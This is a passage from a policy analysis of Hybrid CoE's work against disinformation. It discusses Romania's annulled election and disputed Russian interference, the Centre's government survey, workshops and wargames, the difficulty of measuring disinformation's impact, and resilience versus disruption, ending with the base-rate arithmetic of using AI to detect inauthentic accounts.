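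Russia's role is less settled. The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, noted that the ruling did not explicitly mention external influence. Clipa's *Nordic lessons for Romania's information defense* refers to "documented Russian interference" and cites 85,000 cyberattacks and 25,000 TikTok accounts from the declassified intelligence. These figures show the scale of the activity but not who ordered it. Gabriel Elefteriu of the Council on Geostrategy, a think tank, told Brussels Signal (2025) that the documents contained no concrete evidence of Russian interference.

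Later statements have strengthened the case on hacking. In July 2025 Dan said that NATO, the EU and the UK had all confirmed coordinated Russian cyberattacks on the election, according to Central European Times' *Dan gov't confirms Russian election hacking, citing NATO, EU*. But the court annulled the vote over promotion and money. Dan himself said on 27 November 2026 that Russian influence was not the reason for the annulment, according to Nitu (2026) in *Nicușor Dan, despre anularea alegerilor prezidențiale*. He added that this did not rule out Russian attempts at manipulation, according to ACTMedia's *Decision to annul elections was not based directly on Russian interference* (2026).

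On 3 December Dan said a forthcoming report would detail Georgescu's connections with Russia (Ionescu and Dinu, 2026, *Nicușor Dan*). Simion's party, AUR, had already published a report disputing the claim of Russian interference (Cristescu, 2026, *Raportul AUR despre anularea alegerilor*). Dan and Simion both have a political stake in whether Russia is found to have interfered. A criminal trial may establish more about Georgescu. In August 2026 the High Court allowed proceedings against him and 21 others for alleged actions against the constitutional order (Dumitrescu, 2026, *Romania’s High Court clears trial of far-right ex-candidate Georgescu*).

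### What the recommended measures would have changed

Romania already had rules on labelling campaign material and declaring spending, so enforcing them during the campaign was more urgent than passing new legislation. A working network could have noticed the unlabelled videos, asked who was paying for them and pressed TikTok to act before the vote on 24 November. Instead, the defence council met four days after the vote, and the public saw the intelligence six days after that.

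Earlier action would not have required proof of Russian involvement. It is often hard to establish who is behind an operation, as Turnbull said of cyberattacks, but an election authority can demand a label or a spending record no matter who is running a campaign. Lithuania requires sponsored political posts to state who paid for them, and Canada requires platforms to keep a register of election advertising. Either rule, if enforced, would have brought the question of money to Romanian voters' attention earlier.

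A network would have helped less if its members had been unwilling to act. ECFR's *Romania's election crisis* argues that Romanian institutions underestimated the far right and tolerated radicals in their own ranks. Better enforcement might not have changed the result either. Simion won 41% in the rerun, which suggests that many Romanians wanted a nationalist candidate, regardless of how they had first heard of Georgescu.

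Bay's framework also gives no test for when a court should cancel a vote, which is where Romania needed most help. His advice on recovery covers repairing damage, restoring normal operations and publishing the lessons. The Venice Commission's *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025) partly fills this gap. It treats annulment as a last resort for very exceptional circumstances and restates the principle that courts should be able to annul results where irregularities may have affected the outcome.

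Moldova's parliamentary election of September 2025 went better, despite heavy interference. ODIHR (2026), the election-monitoring office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, repeats the international observers' finding that the vote was competitive but marred by foreign interference, illicit money, cyberattacks and disinformation. Moldova had strengthened its laws against electoral corruption beforehand. The governing pro-European party kept its majority, and the head of the observers from PACE, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, said Russia had failed to get the result it wanted. The outcome is encouraging for early enforcement, but one election isn't enough to tell how much the measures contributed.

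### The risk to free debate

A government that acts against disinformation can distort an election, because it usually has a side in the contest. Culeac, who regards Moldova's defence as a success, says it also brought legal grey zones and controversy. The danger of official action is greater when it targets speech by citizens. Bay acknowledges that domestic actors often operate in legal and ethical grey areas, and asks for a balance that preserves free speech and political participation.

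Krátka Špalková and Poleščuk go further than Bay. According to Hybrid CoE's 2024 summary of their proposals, they want laws to define influence operations and to set out who is accountable for deliberately spreading false information and what the penalty should be. They insist that the definitions conform to the constitution. Even so, a court would have to decide what was false and what the speaker knew, probably long after polling day, and cautious speakers might stay silent in the meantime.

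Romania's annulment drew a stronger form of the same objection. Verfassungsblog's *The Second Round that Wasn't* (2024) called the ruling "extreme and deeply concerning" the day after the court issued it. Augustin Zegrean, a former president of the Constitutional Court, described it as a black stain on the court's history in Novacovici and Hera's interview *INTERVIU Fost președinte CCR* (2026). The Venice Commission did not judge the Romanian decision but stressed that voters must be able to trust that their vote is final. It also warned that cancelling elections over minor misconduct could create mistrust and lower turnout.

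The Constitutional Court replied that voters' freedom to form an opinion includes accurate information about the candidates and protection from unlawful manipulation. A hidden campaign harms free debate because people can't weigh a message properly if they don't know who is paying for it. But this is a better argument for enforcing disclosure during the campaign than for cancelling the vote afterwards. A disclosure label leaves the message in place and lets voters decide what to make of it. The French ministry's rebuttal of the Dominion story did much the same.

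Disclosure does little against a politician who openly makes a false claim of fraud. In that case, Bay advises the election authority to explain how it protects the vote, prepare its responses in advance and publish what it learns from each incident. An independent body should also assess the fraud claims after the election, so that the public doesn't have to rely on the authority's judgement of its own work.

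## The survey, workshops and wargames on countering disinformation

The network has also asked governments what they are doing against disinformation beyond protecting elections. Jakub Kalenský and Hanhijärvi sent a questionnaire about tools and policies to the Participating States, the EU and NATO. In October 2025 they published the results and insights from the Centre's annual workshop for practitioners in Hybrid CoE Research Report 15, *Countering disinformation in the Euro-Atlantic*.

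Kalenský is the network's deputy director. According to the Hybrid CoE profile *Jakub Kalenský*, he has specialised in Russian disinformation since 2015, when he joined the EU diplomatic service's East StratCom Task Force and helped found its EUvsDisinfo campaign. He has first-hand experience of the work, but this also means he is assessing his own profession.

### What governments reported

Kalenský and Hanhijärvi found many good measures in place, but many countries do more to make people aware of disinformation than to limit or punish those who spread it. Many practitioners believe their work is under-resourced. Authorities also seem to lack established ways of cooperating with non-governmental groups.

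The complaint about resources is the weakest of these findings, because officials in most fields would like more money. To show that a team is too small, a researcher would have to compare its budget and staff numbers with its workload. The answers show how officials see their position, and Kalenský and Hanhijärvi are careful to present them as beliefs.

Cooperation is easier to check, since it can be established whether a ministry meets regularly with fact-checkers. But a survey of authorities gives only their side, and a fact-checking group might describe the same meetings differently. Outside views matter because journalists and civil society groups expose many campaigns themselves, and their position has become harder. EU DisinfoLab (2025), a non-governmental group that studies disinformation, warned of platforms rolling back their policies and of attempts to recast such work as "censorship".

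The finding on punishment has the largest consequences for policy, and self-reporting could distort it in two ways. An official who runs public communication may not know what the intelligence services or prosecutors are doing, or may not be free to report it. Governments may disagree about what counts as limiting or punishing a perpetrator. EDMO's *How is disinformation addressed in the member states of the European Union* (2025), a survey of 27 countries by an outside research network, distinguishes criminal laws that hold speakers or publishers accountable from newer rules for online platforms, and a country might have strict platform rules but almost no prosecutions.

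Research Report 15 also includes case studies of innovative national tools, which Kalenský and Hanhijärvi offer as inspiration for other countries. The Centre's earlier *Effective state practices against disinformation* (Jeangène Vilmer, 2021) took a similar approach, examining Sweden, Canada, the United Kingdom and France. Case studies are a good way to spread ideas, but a practice that works in Sweden may depend on a level of trust in government that other countries lack.

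Two measures from 2022 are examples of limiting a perpetrator. The United States released intelligence about Russia's plans against Ukraine, which countered many of the Kremlin's claims before they could spread. The EU banned the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik. In *Cause for concern*, the Centre's Working Paper 29, Hoyle and Šlerka (2024) cite an Institute for Strategic Dialogue study that found traffic to websites of Rossiya Segodnya, the state media group behind Sputnik, fell by an average of 74%. The ban clearly made the sites harder to reach, but traffic figures don't show whether their former readers changed their minds or found the same stories elsewhere.

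### The annual workshop

Kalenský told a Canadian parliamentary committee in 2024 that practitioners from the Participating States meet in Helsinki every year to compare what works, what doesn't and where the gaps are, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. A questionnaire can record that a country has a media literacy programme, but officials are more likely to explain why it disappointed them when talking to colleagues who run similar ones.

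The workshop and the survey both draw on officials from the same governments, so if these officials share a mistaken belief, it will probably appear in both. Researchers could test the findings better by asking journalists, platforms and fact-checkers the same questions.

Kalenský also told the committee that no single countermeasure would solve the problem, and that he had met people who believed in media literacy alone, or even in mockery alone. He groups countermeasures into four "lines of defence", and described three of them in his opening statement:

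- detecting and documenting disinformation
- raising awareness of it, through many different speakers because audiences are fragmented
- repairing weaknesses in the information system, through media literacy, government communication and pressure on social media companies.

None of these directly targets the perpetrators, which is where Research Report 15 later found governments doing less.

Hybrid CoE says the 2026 workshop covered Chinese, Russian and Iranian approaches to disinformation. Including Iran is useful because most studies of state campaigns examine Russia, some examine China and only a few examine Iran, according to *Counter-FIMI* (Colley, 2026), a review for NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence. Officials who have dealt with Iranian campaigns may therefore know things that nobody has published.

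### The wargames

The Centre also trains officials by having them play through a simulated disinformation campaign. Hybrid CoE's *Real-world simulations teach how to defend against disinformation* describes the Helsinki Countering Disinformation Wargame, a series of events from 23 to 27 May 2022 for policymakers, journalists, media influencers and the Centre's own experts.

It began on Monday with a one-day conference, held in person and online. On Tuesday and Wednesday, national teams played a virtual wargame from their capitals, connected to a control cell in Helsinki. A control cell runs the scenario, usually by feeding events to the players and working out the consequences of their decisions. The teams faced Russian disinformation on Tuesday and Chinese disinformation on Wednesday.

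The organisers wanted the teams to practise recognising, responding to and defending against disinformation. A team has to decide whether a hostile story belongs to a campaign, whether a public reply would do more good than harm, and which ministry should make it. These decisions are difficult in real life because officials must make them quickly and with incomplete information. A game lets them make mistakes without real consequences and discover, for example, that two ministries each expected the other to respond.

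On Friday, university students played Malign, a card-driven board game that the Centre developed with the Georgetown University Wargaming Society to help players understand, detect and deter disinformation. A game of the same name, very likely the same one, has since been used in a course on irregular warfare and hybrid threats. The course's director, May-Britt Stumbaum, told DVIDS, the US military's media service, that the game makes participants think like both attacker and defender.

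The Global Engagement Center, a US State Department office that countered foreign propaganda, funded the 2022 project. The office has since closed, and the EU's foreign policy research institute reports that the US government has also shut down the hub that replaced it (EUISS, 2025). Hybrid CoE would need another sponsor for a similar project.

Its more recent courses teach officials to build their own games. Hybrid CoE's *Hybrid threat wargaming builds resilience against the unexpected* describes a two-week course in Helsinki in August 2026, in which participants designed and tested wargames and played hostile factions. The organisers expect them to pass on these skills to colleagues at home. This lets a small organisation reach more people with few resources, provided that the participants do run games when they return.

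David Anthony Prochazka of the Czech defence ministry, who attended, said game designers have to trade realism against playability. A game for training should be easy to play, while a game for analysis should be more realistic, even though that makes it harder to learn. An easy game may leave officials expecting an opponent who follows a plan, whereas the Centre's own research on Russia's proxies found a lot of improvisation.

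The Centre's biggest exercise of 2024 was a regional one on the Western Balkans, held in Vienna in October, according to Hybrid CoE (2025). The Centre later brought Turnbull together with Albania's deputy defence minister and the head of the country's cybersecurity authority at an event in Tirana.

The Centre's accounts of these events include aims and participants' impressions, but no measured effect. Jenny Lindqvist of Sweden's Folke Bernadotte Academy called the 2026 course "inspiring", which is a good sign but doesn't show that she handles a real disinformation campaign better. The Centre could test for such an improvement fairly cheaply by giving officials a short scenario before the course and a comparable one six months later, then comparing their results with those of colleagues still waiting for a place.

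It is harder to find out whether better-trained officials reduce the harm from hybrid threats. Vonk, Kononova and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams to Hybrid Threat Modeling*, attribute the difficulty partly to uncertainty about how countermeasures change an adversary's behaviour. They propose a model of the choices open to each side, the uncertain events between them and what each side stands to gain or lose. The model can help a government compare its options, but its results, like a wargame's, depend on assumptions about the opponent.

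### Measuring the impact of disinformation

To know whether a countermeasure works, a government needs to know how much harm disinformation does without it. Kalenský told the Canadian committee that nobody has a full picture of how many disinformation channels exist, how many messages they send each day or how many people they persuade. He compared this to fighting a pandemic without knowing how many people had caught the virus. CREST's *Estimating the effects on the UK of state information, influence and interference* confirms that researchers have no agreed framework for measuring such effects.

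Hoyle and Šlerka wrote Working Paper 29 to challenge the view, common after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, that Kremlin disinformation was failing in the West. They looked for its influence in opinion polls, public behaviour and outsiders' repetition of Kremlin narratives.

They begin with how the KGB, the Soviet security service, judged its own work. Its officers could count the articles a recruited journalist wrote but struggled to assess anything larger. Stanislav Levchenko, a defector, said the KGB had been heavily involved in the European peace movement but could not claim sole credit for its growth. French polls from the 1960s present the same problem. The share of people with a favourable view of the Soviet Union rose from 25% to 35% in two years, and favourable views of the United States fell from 52% to 22%. The KGB was active in France at the time, but the United States was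 also fighting in Vietnam.

When a politician or newspaper repeats a Kremlin narrative, it reaches people who would never visit a Russian website. People also tend to mistake familiarity for truth, so repetition can make a false claim seem more credible. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. In one case, Russian state television falsely claimed that Russia could disable any hostile ship or plane by jamming its electronics. British tabloids repeated the story, then Fox News did, and readers shared the Fox article more than 27,000 times.

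Researchers could trace that story from one outlet to the next, so it is good evidence that Russian content reached a Western audience. Copied wording is equally strong evidence, and researchers found that British tabloids had reproduced text from RT and Sputnik without attribution. The evidence is much weaker when a politician simply agrees with Moscow. Hoyle and Šlerka include Pope Francis's remark that the invasion was "perhaps somehow either provoked or not prevented", but a person can reach that opinion without Russian propaganda. Even tracing a story's spread doesn't show how many people believed it.

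**Opinion polls.** In September 2022, YouGov asked people in 25 countries about Russia's justifications for the invasion. In most of them, about 10% of respondents accepted most of the claims. Three countries stood out:

| Share who said the claim was probably or definitely true | Greece | Hungary | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainians were committing mass murder or "genocide" against ethnic Russians before the invasion | 39% | 34% | 21% |
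| Ukraine's government had fallen under Nazi influence | 43% | 28% | 26% |

Hoyle and Šlerka say that around one in three people in each of the three countries believed the genocide claim, which overstates the Italian figure. But belief in both claims was high given how specific they are, and the Kremlin had promoted them for years, so it is reasonable to think that its propaganda contributed.

The poll can't show how much the campaign contributed, because it measures how many people believe a claim but not how many would have believed it without the campaign. If 30% of Greeks would have believed the genocide claim anyway, because they distrust NATO or heard it from a Greek politician, the campaign added nine percentage points. If only 5% would have, it added 34. Hoyle and Šlerka acknowledge that without a baseline measurement, nobody can know how far disinformation has moved opinion.

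In autumn 2022, 64% of Serbian respondents blamed Western actors for the war and 15% blamed Russia. Daniel Sunter, an analyst in Belgrade, told Hoyle and Šlerka that hostility to the West in Serbia is long-standing and deeply ingrained. This hostility may make Serbs more receptive to Russian propaganda, but many might have blamed the West even without the propaganda.

Hoyle and Šlerka also treat uncertainty as a sign that disinformation has succeeded, because the Kremlin often wants to create doubt rather than win agreement. After the poisoning of the former Russian officer Sergei Skripal in Salisbury in 2018, Russian state media published 138 alternative accounts, and 19% of British respondents were unsure whether Russia was responsible. But some people answer "don't know" to almost any question about foreign affairs, so a rise in uncertainty after the alternative accounts were published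 would be better evidence than a single poll.

The evidence from public behaviour is the most dramatic and the hardest to interpret. In the Czech Republic, a website with Kremlin ties promoted the story that the government was letting foreign interests profit from the country's lithium. Mainstream parties adopted the story, parliament held an extraordinary session, and Andrej Babiš's party ANO won the 2017 election. Hoyle and Šlerka present this as evidence that disinformation can shape election outcomes. They show that the story entered the campaign, but they don't estimate how many votes it changed or whether ANO would have won without it.

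Working Paper 29 makes a good case that Kremlin narratives reach Western audiences and that sizeable minorities believe some of them. Its claim to demonstrate influence is too strong, and its conclusion is more cautious. Hoyle and Šlerka write there that no indicator is sufficient alone, and that without better research the debate about the scale of the impact "remains purely speculative". They recommend combining surveys, interviews and focus groups with experiments in which researchers show people specific messages and track their opinions.

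An experiment can establish cause if researchers randomly assign people to see a message or not, because the two groups should then differ otherwise only by chance. Experiments are weaker at measuring long-term effects. The KGB relied on the cumulative effect of years of propaganda, whereas recent studies tend to measure short-term effects, such as those of seeing some tweets. If a study finds that one post changes almost nothing, thousands of posts might still have a slow effect, but the study doesn't show that they do. Colley is more sceptical than Hoyle and Šlerka, citing almost a century of research on political communication which suggests that the effects are usually limited.

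The lack of good measurements also helps propagandists exaggerate their impact. Ladislav Bittman, who ran disinformation for communist Czechoslovakia, said the KGB judged a message partly by the attention and public discussion it generated abroad. Russian contractors still take credit for events they may not have influenced. According to CEPA's *We're Winning, Say Russia's Fake News Manufacturers*, the Social Design Agency claimed in a leaked document that the world saw the far right's gains in the European Parliament elections as a success for Russian foreign policy.

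These contractors also count Western media attention as a success, and an alarming article may introduce a false story to more people than the campaign did. Governments that concentrate on raising awareness run this risk. They can reduce it by stating how few real users engaged with a campaign and by explaining the method without repeating the most memorable claims. Staying silent also has drawbacks, because platforms and other governments need to know which accounts to look for.

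### Resilience or disruption

Governments can build resilience, making the public harder to mislead, through media literacy and support for independent journalism. They can also disrupt campaigns by removing accounts, sanctioning propaganda firms and prosecuting the people who work for them. Research Report 15 suggests that governments have neglected disruption, and the Centre has increasingly argued for more of it. In *Defending Europe against hybrid warfare*, a joint study with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Hybrid CoE says that resilience alone is not enough and calls for effective deterrence as well.

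Hybrid CoE's *Turning strategy into praxis*, which draws on tabletop exercises from 2020 to 2023, warns that relying too much on resilience and on avoiding escalation can invite exploitation. The concern is sensible because an attacker who faces no penalty can keep trying. But the exercises are better evidence of how Western officials think about deterrence than of how Moscow would respond to it.

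Colley reviewed English-language research on countermeasures published since 2016. He found supporting evidence for fact-checking, media literacy and "prebunking" (warning people about a false claim or a manipulative technique before they meet it). Evidence for most other measures is limited. Kalenský, like most specialists, advises using many measures at once. There is little direct evidence for this, because most studies test one measure at a time. The approach is still reasonable, since the measures address different parts of the problem.

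Colley divides disruption into tactical measures, which restrict the spread of content, and strategic ones, which target the people who produce it. The research indicates that disruption can reduce the spread of content in the short term and raise the producers' costs. It is uncertain whether disruption deters them from trying again, and Colley found hardly any research on how it affects their decisions.

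There is some reason to doubt that it does. Russia failed to get the result it wanted in Moldova's 2025 election, but the *4th Threat Report* from the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, describes operators reusing the same methods in Armenia. They did not stop after being exposed and failing, though they might have done more if Moldova had not resisted. The EEAS itself has the more modest aim of making campaigns so difficult that their sponsors reconsider whether they are worth the money.

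The main objection to disruption is its side effects. Sanctions and prosecutions may provoke retaliation, and removing content can restrict free speech or feed accusations of censorship. Governments also depend on platforms to take accounts down, which may conflict with the platforms' business interests. Media literacy has few of these problems and is useful whoever is behind a campaign. Colley nevertheless argues that governments should judge each case by its political, legal and social context rather than reject disruption on principle.

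His argument is convincing for measures that make an operator's work harder or more expensive with little risk to ordinary users, such as seizing fake news domains or freezing a contractor's assets, but weaker for removing posts by citizens who repeat a foreign narrative because they believe it. Governments should continue to invest in resilience, which has better evidence behind it, and use disruption against identified operators without counting on it to deter them.

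They first have to identify the operators, and AI can help. It can search millions of posts for copied text, translate them and pick out accounts that act together. It could also help researchers study images and video, which Colley says they have neglected in favour of text because text is easier to quantify. With enough access to platform data, researchers could use these methods to answer Kalenský's questions about the number of channels and messages, but not his question about how many people those messages persuade.

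Hanhijärvi's study of Chinese and Russian AI recommends combining AI detection with human judgement, and arithmetic supports this advice. If 1,000 of a platform's million accounts are inauthentic, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the genuine ones will flag 900 inauthentic accounts and 9,990 genuine ones. Only about one flagged account in twelve will be inauthentic. The detector has still narrowed a million accounts to fewer than 11,000, but an analyst has to check those for shared administrators, payments or other links before a platform removes anyone or a government accuses another state.
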